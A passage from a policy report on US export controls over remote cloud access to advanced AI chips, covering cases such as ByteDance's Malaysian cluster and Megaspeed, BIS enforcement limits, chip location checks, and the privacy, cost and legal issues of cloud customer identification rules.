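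Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and the server maker Aivres would supply it, according to Tom's Hardware. The sale to Aolani did not need a US licence, though a sale to ByteDance would have, even for delivery to Malaysia. Nvidia said ByteDance could lawfully use the cluster as long as it was built in compliance with US export controls. Aolani told Reuters that it fully complied with the rules.

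At 40,000 TPP per chip, the cluster would have a combined TPP of:

36,000 × 40,000 = 1.44 billion

That is 120 times the threshold in the November rule. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the threshold in President Biden's order. If Aolani was already supplying this service when BIS published the rule, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. ByteDance also runs very large recommender systems, which the rule exempts. To qualify for that exemption, Aolani would have to show that more than 99% of the cluster was used for them.

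Before the deal, Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware, so it would depend heavily on ByteDance as a customer. The more a cluster is dedicated to a single tenant, the easier it also is to argue that someone exported the chips "for" that tenant, a question that remains unsettled for deals made before the rule.

### Rentals in Indonesia and Singapore

The Decoder reported that ByteDance was discussing capacity in Indonesia. Megaspeed had sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where the chips appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Cherney.

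Singapore often hosts the company that signs the contract rather than the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia went to other countries and never entered Singapore, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). An investigation may therefore need company records from Singapore, an inspection in Malaysia and information about a user in China.

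### State-linked customers of American clouds

Some Chinese public bodies have rented computing power from American cloud providers through intermediaries. In August 2024 a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account, obtained through a Chinese company, with access to A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with US law.

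At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 hours on an H100, fewer than the start-up with 64 chips used in two weeks. A customer this small would never reach a threshold designed for leading models. Renting the chips was also generally legal. An identity check that covered only the account holder would have identified the intermediary but not the university.

Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that Chinese universities under US restrictions had also bought Nvidia chips. Customer checks by cloud providers would not prevent such purchases.

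### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Senator Cotton (2025), a Republican who asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company, called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said that a company from outside China owned all of Megaspeed and ran it, and that none of the shareholders were in China. Both could be accurate, because a company can change owners and keep its old business relationships.

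Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Reporters for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found two employees at its Singapore office when they visited on a weekday in 2025. The small staff proves nothing, since a company that rents out machines in other countries doesn't need many people in Singapore, but a supplier could reasonably have asked who was running so large a business.

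Part of that business was renting chips to Alibaba at many sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia described the service as permitted cloud activity. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a related firm, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, the rental was probably lawful before November 2026.

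Megaspeed is suspected of illegally transferring some of the chips it imported. American officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed to account for, Tom's Hardware reported. Megaspeed denies any illicit transfers. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The US Justice Department was still pursuing a criminal investigation.

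On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges that three people conspired to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of "Megaspeed and its Customers", as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, financed the servers and used his own companies to hide the real buyers, and that two former officials of a US server maker, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, helped him.

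Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The Associated Press identified the server maker as Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating. The indictment does not charge Megaspeed itself.

In March, prosecutors charged Liaw and Chang over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, later identified the company as one behind Thailand's national AI effort. In a response reprinted by The Edge Singapore, Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was not involved. US authorities had not publicly accused either company.

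| Case | Where the user got the computing power | Legal status at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance and Aolani | Malaysia, over a network | Lawful, according to Nvidia |
| Shenzhen University and Amazon | Over a network, through an intermediary | Generally lawful |
| Alibaba and Megaspeed | Southeast Asia, over a network | Probably lawful |
| Shao's alleged orders for Megaspeed and others | China, from smuggled servers | A crime, if proved |
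| The alleged $2.5 billion server scheme | China, from smuggled servers | A crime, if proved |

### How much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify remote use when it announced the November rule. For two providers, remote use can be roughly estimated from the reported cases.

Measured by 16-bit speed, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would equal about 91,000 H100s. They would cost about $69,000 each, including servers. At that price, Megaspeed's $2 billion would buy about 29,000 similar chips, equal to about 73,000 H100s. This figure is less certain because Megaspeed probably bought some older models too.

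The total would be about 164,000 H100 equivalents if Aolani built the whole cluster and Chinese companies rented all the chips Megaspeed bought, and about 36,000 if Aolani built nothing and Chinese companies rented half of Megaspeed's chips. The total for all providers could be well above this range, because newspapers don't report most rental contracts.

A better estimate would start with customs records of chip imports in each country, compare them with the power capacity of known data centres, and subtract the chips that non-Chinese tenants use. The last step is the hardest because contracts are private. Licence applications under section 744.24 may soon help, because every operator above 12 million TPP is supposed to apply. The applications won't cover operators that stay below the threshold or ignore the rule.

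### Where information about the customer gets lost

In the ByteDance deal, Nvidia would sell chips to Aivres, which would sell them to Aolani, which would rent them to ByteDance. The final user was known in this case, but a reseller at the end of the chain could have hidden that user's identity.

The Johor case also involved a landlord. Speedmatrix reportedly ran Alibaba's chips in a building owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Such a landlord typically supplies space, power and cooling and does not see users log in. It can tell that a tenant's machines are busy, but the tenant keeps the list of users.

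If a provider has no staff, bank account or parent company in the United States, BIS has no easy way to seize its records or collect a fine. BIS can still stop the provider from getting more American chips. That threat matters to a company that plans to expand, but it matters much less to one that already has all the hardware it needs for a three-year contract.

Small GPU firms may have no staff assigned to check customers. On a marketplace, a hundred owners might each rent out eight H100s to Chinese companies. The total would exceed 12 million TPP, but no single owner would come close. It is unclear whether machines that share only a website count as "linked data centres".

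Investigations also take longer than rentals. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, and BIS put it on the Entity List in November 2026. In the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, a customer with 32,500 H100s could have completed five consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The bills and contracts would still exist after the runs ended, but the provider could no longer monitor or stop them.

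### What a provider can do about a suspicious customer

Suppose a Singapore reseller rents 700 H100s from the Osaka data centre and says its clients are app developers in Southeast Asia. The operator then notices that nearly all connections come from Shanghai and that a company in Hong Kong pays the bills. The reseller asks for another 300 chips, which would bring its total to 15.8 million TPP.

The operator's easiest option is to hold back the extra chips and ask who the clients are. If the reseller supplies names and contracts, the operator can trace the owners and work out whether it needs a licence. Under the rule's definition of knowledge, the operator cannot safely ignore a vague answer, even though it doesn't prove that the clients are Chinese. Asking also warns a dishonest reseller. American banks are barred from telling customers that they have reported them, but cloud providers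 have no equivalent procedure.

The operator could suspend a suspected customer's existing service within minutes. If the suspicion were wrong, the operator would have interrupted a legitimate job and might owe compensation, so its contract should allow suspension during its checks. Reducing the service gradually would do less damage, but it would give a customer training a model more time to finish.

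The operator could also report the reseller to BIS. It has no general duty to do so, but voluntary reports can start investigations. Singapore opened a fraud case over servers in 2025 after an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025).

If one data centre operator refuses a reseller, the reseller can approach another the next day. Prosecutors describe the same problem with server purchases in the Megaspeed case. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, knowing that Megaspeed was the real buyer. The broker has pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list that June, but according to the indictment, Liaw invited Shao to order another 256 servers in July.

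Super Micro's compliance check identified Megaspeed as a customer the company should not supply. The check allegedly failed because the hold applied to Megaspeed's name, and an insider knew how to place the order under another one. A cloud provider's sales staff could do the same for a customer who brings in large commissions. Staff who earn money from a risky account should therefore not be the ones who approve it.

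### What BIS can do

BIS can ask suppliers for records, inspect chips, refuse licences, restrict a company and impose fines. It used several of these powers against Megaspeed. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The next month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

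Accounts of that handover differ. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). The account comes mostly from unnamed officials, and the department says it acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). If the report is right, a shortage of evidence or staff was not BIS's only problem.

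On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The companies now need a licence for any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. Alibaba said the listing of its subsidiary was a mistake and that it would pursue legal remedies.

BIS could act before any trial because a listing doesn't require proof of a crime. Its rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. BIS also did not have to invite comments first. A listing is therefore the quickest serious penalty available against a foreign provider, but it can hurt an innocent company.

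A listing doesn't disable the chips the company already has. Megaspeed can't easily buy new ones or get American spare parts, so its service should deteriorate over time. In the meantime, its existing customers could in principle keep using the machines, subject to the separate limit on supplying Chinese companies.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a violator up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the Osaka operator rented out 1,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each without a required licence, the rental would be worth $4.3 million and the maximum fine would be $8.6 million. BIS might instead base the fine on the value of the chips, which would be much higher. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

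The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration. It also claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases compared with the Biden administration. A few large settlements could produce that increase, so it is weak evidence of how likely BIS is to catch any particular company. The statement mentions no case over remote access, which is unsurprising because rental seldom broke the law before November.

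BIS has to enforce the new rule alongside its controls on other goods, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than a tenth of the cost of ByteDance's planned cluster. The agency has a few hundred staff, many of whom process licences rather than investigate companies. It could probably examine the ten or twenty largest foreign providers closely, but it would need many more people to check every small GPU firm in Asia.

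### Why a chip's location does not identify its user

Inspectors can check whether a chip is still where its owner said it would be. Fortune reported in 2025 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia for this reason. But inspections can fail. In the $2.5 billion case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working "dummy" servers for inspectors after shipping the real ones.

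An electronic check would be harder to fool with a dummy. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to support location checks. In one common design, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The computer then verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km and could be in Johor. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is less informative because either distance or network congestion could have caused the delay.

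This method could help establish whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in its data centres, but it can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor returns the same signature in the same 2 milliseconds whether Alibaba or a Malaysian hospital rents it, because the trusted computer communicates with the chip and receives no information about who has logged in.

Knowing a user's location would not show whether section 744.24 applies either, because the section depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Alibaba, which is headquartered in China, could employ engineers who connect from Singapore.

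### What host governments require

Malaysia has cooperated more since the US rule appeared, at least in public. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later, after Washington announced new restrictions, he said operators should comply with them (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

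Malaysia's government then advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies on the Entity List, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If operators follow the advice, it could have a more immediate effect than the listing. A landlord that ends Speedmatrix's lease cuts off power to chips already in Malaysia, which BIS can't do. But the advice isn't legally binding, and an operator with a valuable contract may wait to see whether the government enforces it.

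Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Strict enforcement would drive away those customers, but Malaysia could lose its supply of American chips if enforcement is lax.

Singapore distinguishes more firmly between US law and its own. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Wong said in November. But his government helps with American inspections and investigates companies that break Singaporean law. It has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

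This approach can catch a company that lies to its supplier about who will use the servers, because that may be fraud in Singapore. But if a company openly rented chips to a Chinese developer without a US licence, Singapore would have no obvious offence to investigate, and BIS would have to rely on its own penalties.

Cooperation also depends on the US government. Wong said Singapore had asked for US information about Megaspeed but had not received all of it. More than a year after their officials inspected the company together, the two governments were still trying to verify documents and determine where the end users were.

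## What customer checks cost in privacy

A rule that helps investigators find out who used a company's chips also creates files on many people who have done nothing wrong. The 2024 US proposal would have covered every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, including people who rent one small web server.

### Finding out who is foreign

A provider can't identify its foreign customers without asking every customer for proof of status. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that Americans could prove citizenship or permanent residence with a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, but not with a driver's licence, because foreign visitors can get one too. A provider that expects an audit would probably keep copies to prove that it had checked, so a rule about foreigners could leave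 cloud companies holding scans of millions of Americans' passports.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) and CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, also argued that the emergency powers behind the proposal, which concern foreign transactions, don't allow the government to make an American company collect records about purely American business. The Commerce Department could answer that it has to check some Americans to find the foreigners, but that answer gets weaker as more documents are required.

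The best way to reduce the loss of privacy is to check fewer customers. Suppose providers must check only customers who rent at least 1,000 AI chips. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost $48,000 a day, and hardly anyone spends that much as a private individual. The provider could require these customers to be companies and skip checks on everyone else. It would still need personal details of the companies' directors and beneficial owners. If 200 companies have five such people each, the provider holds files on 1,000 people, far fewer than if it checked a million ordinary accounts.

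### What the records reveal

The 2024 proposal would have linked each customer's verified name to a log of the time and IP address of every use of the account. If a reporter rented a server to receive documents from sources, the provider's file would contain the reporter's home address and card number, and the log would show roughly when the reporter was at home, at the office or abroad.

The proposal's wide definition of IaaS increases the privacy risk because it includes domain name resolvers and proxy services. A resolver's operator can see which websites a user looks up, and a proxy's operator can see where the user's traffic goes. The proposal didn't require providers to record any of this, but such records become much more sensitive once the provider knows the user's name.

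People living under repressive governments often use proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt their traffic. i2Coalition argued that the text of the proposal doesn't cover VPNs, but feared that BIS would include them as proxy services. A provider might then have to turn away users whose identity it couldn't verify. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), from a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, warned of harm to civil society organisations. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* raised a similar concern about free speech.

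These objections are much weaker if the rule covers only large rentals of AI chips. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight can rely mainly on non-confidential information that providers already have, such as chip-hours. For the same reason, Egan and Heim wrote that controlling chips through the cloud requires no privacy trade-offs. That seems right for chip counts but too optimistic for the rest of their scheme, which would collect owners' home addresses and send some customers' details to the government.

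For a large AI developer, most of the sensitive information is commercial. A competitor who learned that it had rented 32,500 chips in June could guess when its next model would appear. Confidential computing doesn't hide the size of the rental or the name on the contract.

### Stolen records, government demands and new uses

South Korea's experience shows the risk of storing users' identities. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the popular services Nate and Cyworld, when South Korea had about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year.

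The Center for Democracy & Technology expected cloud customer files to attract the same kinds of attackers that the US proposal was meant to stop. Stolen identities would help those attackers pass the checks. i2Coalition cited a 2023 report that predicted the market for fraudulent identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. The report was by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president.

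The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers, but it said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs. Its conclusion is therefore the judgement of experienced people whose industry would have to pay for the checks.

Governments may want the files for other purposes too. Congress intended the Bank Secrecy Act from the start to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and the act's early rules let the Treasury share some reports with other agencies. Tax investigators could also use a file that a cloud provider creates to trace hackers, unless the law limits what the file can be used for. A provider with offices abroad may also receive demands from foreign governments.

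Shorter retention reduces all these risks. The proposal's two-year retention period starts only when the customer leaves, so if a customer stays for five years, the provider would keep the record of their first login for seven years. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy Americans' proof of status promptly after checking it, and to keep less information about foreigners for less time.

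A provider could delete a passport scan and keep a note of the document type and the date and result of the check. But investigators who later suspected a forgery couldn't examine the scan. Export controls also limit what a provider can delete, because the EAR generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years.

Another option is to look for abuse instead of checking identities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on the proposal's exemption for abuse-prevention programmes, including a version run by a consortium. This doesn't necessarily protect privacy better, since the provider has to watch what customers do. i2Coalition noted that one of the exemption's risk factors is suspicious identity information, which a provider can spot only if it collects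 identity information.

### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Sometimes a provider only needs to know one fact about a customer, such as whether the customer is under sanctions. Cryptography can let the provider check this without learning the customer's name.

Suppose a programmer in Nairobi wants to rent a server. A bank checks her passport and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone, containing her name, her nationality and a secret number. When she opens the cloud account, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the provider that she holds a valid credential and meets the conditions, but reveals nothing else about her. The provider checks the proof using the bank's public key.

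The phone also combines the secret number with the provider's name to make a pseudonym. She always has the same pseudonym at that provider, so she can't pose as 100 different customers. She has a different one at another provider, so the two companies can't match their records by pseudonym.

If someone used a customer's account for an attack, investigators would have only her pseudonym. Her phone could encrypt her name so that only an independent body could read it, and the law could require a court order before that body did so. But the body's key would be extremely valuable to hackers and governments. The system also can't stop a customer from selling the use of her credential.

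A company could use a similar credential to prove that its ultimate parent is not headquartered in China. Whoever issues the credential would still have to trace the parent, which is the hardest part of the check. Separate pseudonyms would also prevent providers from adding up the chips that one company rents in several places.

| Way to reduce the privacy cost | Catching cyberattackers | Denying computing power to rival states | Seeing who trains the most capable models |
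| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High threshold | Fails, because attackers rent very little | Works for large clusters, less well for split jobs | Works well |
| Checks on companies only | Fails, because attackers can sign up as individuals | Works if large rentals require a company | Works |
| Short retention | Hurts investigations that start late | Works for login records, less well for ownership and usage records | Works once the government has its report |
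| Proof without a name | Works only if investigators can recover the name | Works partly | Fails, because the government wants the name |

### When the US government can demand business records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts have been much more willing to let the government require companies to keep records than to let it inspect those records at will.

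In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks record customers' identities and copy many of their cheques. The bank was a party to the transactions, and the government could see the records only through existing legal process. A cloud provider is also a party to its rentals, so courts would probably uphold a duty to keep customer files.

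The court also upheld the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it didn't decide whether those reports violated customers' rights, because no customer in the case claimed to have made such a transaction. Two of the six justices in the majority added that extending the reporting significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. A duty to report large training runs might raise the same questions.

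In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had given his bank. The ruling is the basis of the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with a company. According to the court's summary, reproduced by Tax Notes, investigators can subpoena the bank even if they already plan to prosecute the customer.

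Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings on phone location data have weakened the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that obtaining a week of location records from a phone company was a search, which generally requires a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this to two hours of location data held by Google, even though users had switched the service on themselves. The court compared the data to emails and documents that a user stores on Google's servers but "reasonably views as his own".

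The code and data on a rented server resemble those documents. The name, card number and chip-hours on a bill look more like the bank records in *Miller*, which the court still distinguishes from location data. Login addresses are harder to classify, because six months of them could show where an engineer lived and travelled.

Before *Chatrie*, some courts had applied the older doctrine broadly to digital records. A federal appeals court treated customer records at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase like bank records, according to The Sentinel (2026). The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information. But a challenge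 to the collection of names and billing details would probably still fail. Foreigners living abroad, the main subjects of the 2024 proposal, have little or no Fourth Amendment protection.

The provider also has rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city law that made hotels record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court struck down the inspection rule because a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty, but the court left the duty to keep the records in place.

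By the same reasoning, BIS could require providers to keep customer files but couldn't simply fine a provider for refusing an inspector. It could instead issue an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require evidence of a violation. This protects customers only modestly, because the provider decides whether to object. The court allows looser inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but it had recognised only four, including gun dealing and mining, and cloud computing has no comparable history of regulation.

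### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 was a more immediate problem for the proposal's reports on AI training. It generally forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer information to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The reports would have given the government customers' names, contact details and means of payment without any of these.

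Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the Stored Communications Act's definition of these companies closely matches the proposal's definition of IaaS. A regulation can't override a statute, and they argued that the older emergency powers law behind the proposal can't override the Act either, because the Act is later and more specific. The proposal didn't mention this conflict. Richard Salgado used to direct law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence director.

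The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same objection and suggested that the government use the legal process the Act already provides. A subpoena would be enough for most of the information, though login addresses might require a court order. But the government can't issue a subpoena until it knows whom to ask about, and it was supposed to learn that from the reports.

The Act allows disclosure if the customer consents. A provider could ask for consent in its contract, but a court might not accept consent that the government in effect forces on every customer. Consent would be more convincing from a company that wants 10,000 chips and needs its provider to apply for a licence. Congress could also add an exception for large rentals of AI chips. The Act doesn't stop providers from keeping records, and it generally lets them share customer details with one another, so antitrust law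 is probably the bigger obstacle to finding customers who split their work among several clouds.

### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers American providers that offer services to people in the EU. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Center for Democracy & Technology considered the proposal's retention rules inconsistent with these requirements.

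The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or member state law. A provider following a US rule would need another justification, most likely a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's. An order from a foreign authority isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, although the provider may have other grounds for handing over the data. A provider that collects enough data about a customer in Munich to avoid an American fine could therefore risk a European one, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

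The GDPR generally does not cover information about a company, but it does cover the names and addresses of the company's directors and owners. Checks on large corporate customers are therefore much easier to justify than checks on everyone, but they are not exempt from the GDPR.

The EU could pass its own customer identification law. In 2020 its Court of Justice allowed governments to require keeping records of everyone's civil identity, but set much stricter limits on records of people's communications and location. In 2022 the court struck down unrestricted public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. Cloud providers in Europe may therefore need to show a legitimate interest to look up who owns a customer.

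### India's 2022 order

India has tried something close to the strictest kind of check. On 28 April 2022 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centres, cloud providers, VPN companies and firms that rent out virtual servers to validate customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. They also had to record who owned each customer, why it wanted the service and which IP addresses it used, and to keep all this information for at least five years after the customer left. The order covered both Indians and foreigners, with accounts of any size, though CERT-In later said that companies' internal VPNs were exempt.

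The large cloud companies stayed in India, but ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from the country by late June, when the order was due to take effect. Proton VPN followed in September, shortly before a postponed deadline for the customer checks. The four VPN companies promise not to log their users' activity, so the order threatened the main thing they sell. Some continued to offer Indian IP addresses through servers in places such as Singapore. Indian customers could keep using these services, but the Indian authorities no longer had servers in the country to inspect.

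There is little public evidence that the order has helped to catch attackers. CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million cybersecurity incidents in both 2021 and 2022, 1.6 million in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. The increase may partly reflect the order's requirement that organisations report incidents within six hours, so it doesn't prove that the order failed. The number of cases that investigators solved with the new customer records would be a better measure, but CERT-In does not appear to have published it.

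The departures support i2Coalition's prediction that privacy-conscious users would move to providers elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what AI chip customers would do, because a developer that needs a large cluster has fewer providers to choose from and usually signs a contract in its own name.

### Real-name registration in China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires users to give their real identity for internet access, telephone service, domain registration, online publishing and messaging. Companies must refuse service to anyone who doesn't. Anyone who owns a website hosted on a server in mainland China must also register it with the authorities through the hosting company. Cloud providers there ask individuals for an identity card and companies for a business licence.

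The US proposal was much narrower. It targeted foreigners, left most files with the provider and did not aim to control what people published. But a verified name behind every server can help police find the author of a banned website as easily as an attacker, so customers' protection depends on the rules about who can see the file. Chinese police face far weaker limits on seeing these files than those in *Patel*.

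Since July 2025 a Chinese state service has let people prove their identity to websites without giving the websites their names, which protects them against careless companies. The service resembles the credential on the Nairobi programmer's phone, except that the government can always connect the proof to the person, so it does not protect users against the state.

Even China's system hasn't stopped people from using others' identities. In 2020 the authorities began a national campaign against the trade in phone cards and bank accounts registered in other people's names, which fraudsters were buying in bulk. An American or foreign attacker could likewise buy a verified cloud account.

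### The data needed for a broad and a narrow check

The 2024 proposal is a good model for a check on all accounts. The table compares it with a hypothetical check on companies that rent at least 1,000 AI chips.

| Data | Check on all accounts | Check on large AI-chip customers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who supply documents | Potentially every customer, to find out who is foreign | Directors and main owners of perhaps a few hundred companies |
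| Name and contact details | Full name, home or business address, email, telephone | Company name, registered address and a named contact |
| Proof of status | Passport or green card, even from Americans | Company register entry and location of the ultimate parent's head office |
| Owners | Anyone with 25% or substantial control, to find foreign owners | The same, plus the chain of parent companies |
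| Payment | Card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Company bank account |
| Network addresses | Every login, with date and time | Countries from which staff connect, with full logs only for an investigation |
| Computing use | Not needed to identify an attacker | Type and number of chips, and hours of use |
| Retention | At least two years after the account closes or was last used | Five years for ownership and usage records, with passport scans deleted after the check |

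## Effects on the cloud business and on Chinese AI development

Customer checks cost providers money and give customers less privacy. When the Commerce Department proposed its identification rule, it estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that American providers would together spend between $277,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover.

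The low estimate assumes 20 firms that each open 100 accounts a year for foreign customers. The high estimate assumes 1,837 firms that each open 1,000. Both assume that an operations manager, who costs $118 an hour including overheads, spends about 20 minutes checking each customer, which comes to $39 per customer.

Twenty minutes may be enough to verify an individual with a readable passport scan, but it is far too little for a Singapore company owned through the Cayman Islands. The department also allowed 20 minutes for reporting a large training run, although the report has to describe the customer's security and its breaches over four years. The department's total cost estimate leaves out the costs to foreign resellers and any sales that American providers lose. It put the government's cost of reviewing notifications at $409,200, but its own inputs (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours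 each at $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1.02 million. The department did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data.

Most commenters in 2021 said that any such rule would burden providers, according to the department's summary quoted by DataBreachToday.

### Cost per customer at a small and a large cloud

Some costs don't depend on how many customers a provider has. The table applies the department's low figures to a small GPU firm without foreign resellers, and its high figures to a large cloud provider with them. The large provider's 100,000 new foreign customers are hypothetical. The department assumed at most 1,000 per firm, which seems much too low for a company like Amazon, especially because free-trial users count as customers.

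| Yearly cost | Small GPU firm | Large cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New foreign customers | 100 | 100,000 |
| Learning the rule and writing the program, spread over ten years | $1,496 | $1,496 |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Annual certification | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Dealing with foreign resellers and reports | None | $13,093 |
| Checks at $38.94 each | $3,894 | $3.89 million |
| Total | $11,991 | $3.95 million |
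| Cost per new customer | $120 | $39.52 |

The small firm pays three times as much per customer. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* explains that if the firm only resells another American provider's capacity, it could adopt that provider's program instead of writing its own. If it could also rely on that provider's updates, its cost would fall to about $59.

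Both figures are small compared with the price of renting many AI chips. The start-up that rented 64 chips for two weeks would pay about $43,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a $120 check adds 0.3%. But someone who rents a web server for $5 a month pays $60 a year, and even the large cloud's check would cost two thirds of that. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every IaaS customer, but not to checking only those who rent many AI chips.

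The department considered exempting small firms but decided that attackers would use them, according to the same Federal Register notice. That reasoning makes sense for cyberattacks, but a rule aimed at large training runs could safely exempt any provider with only a few hundred chips, because nobody could train a leading model on so few.

### The American exemption in Asia

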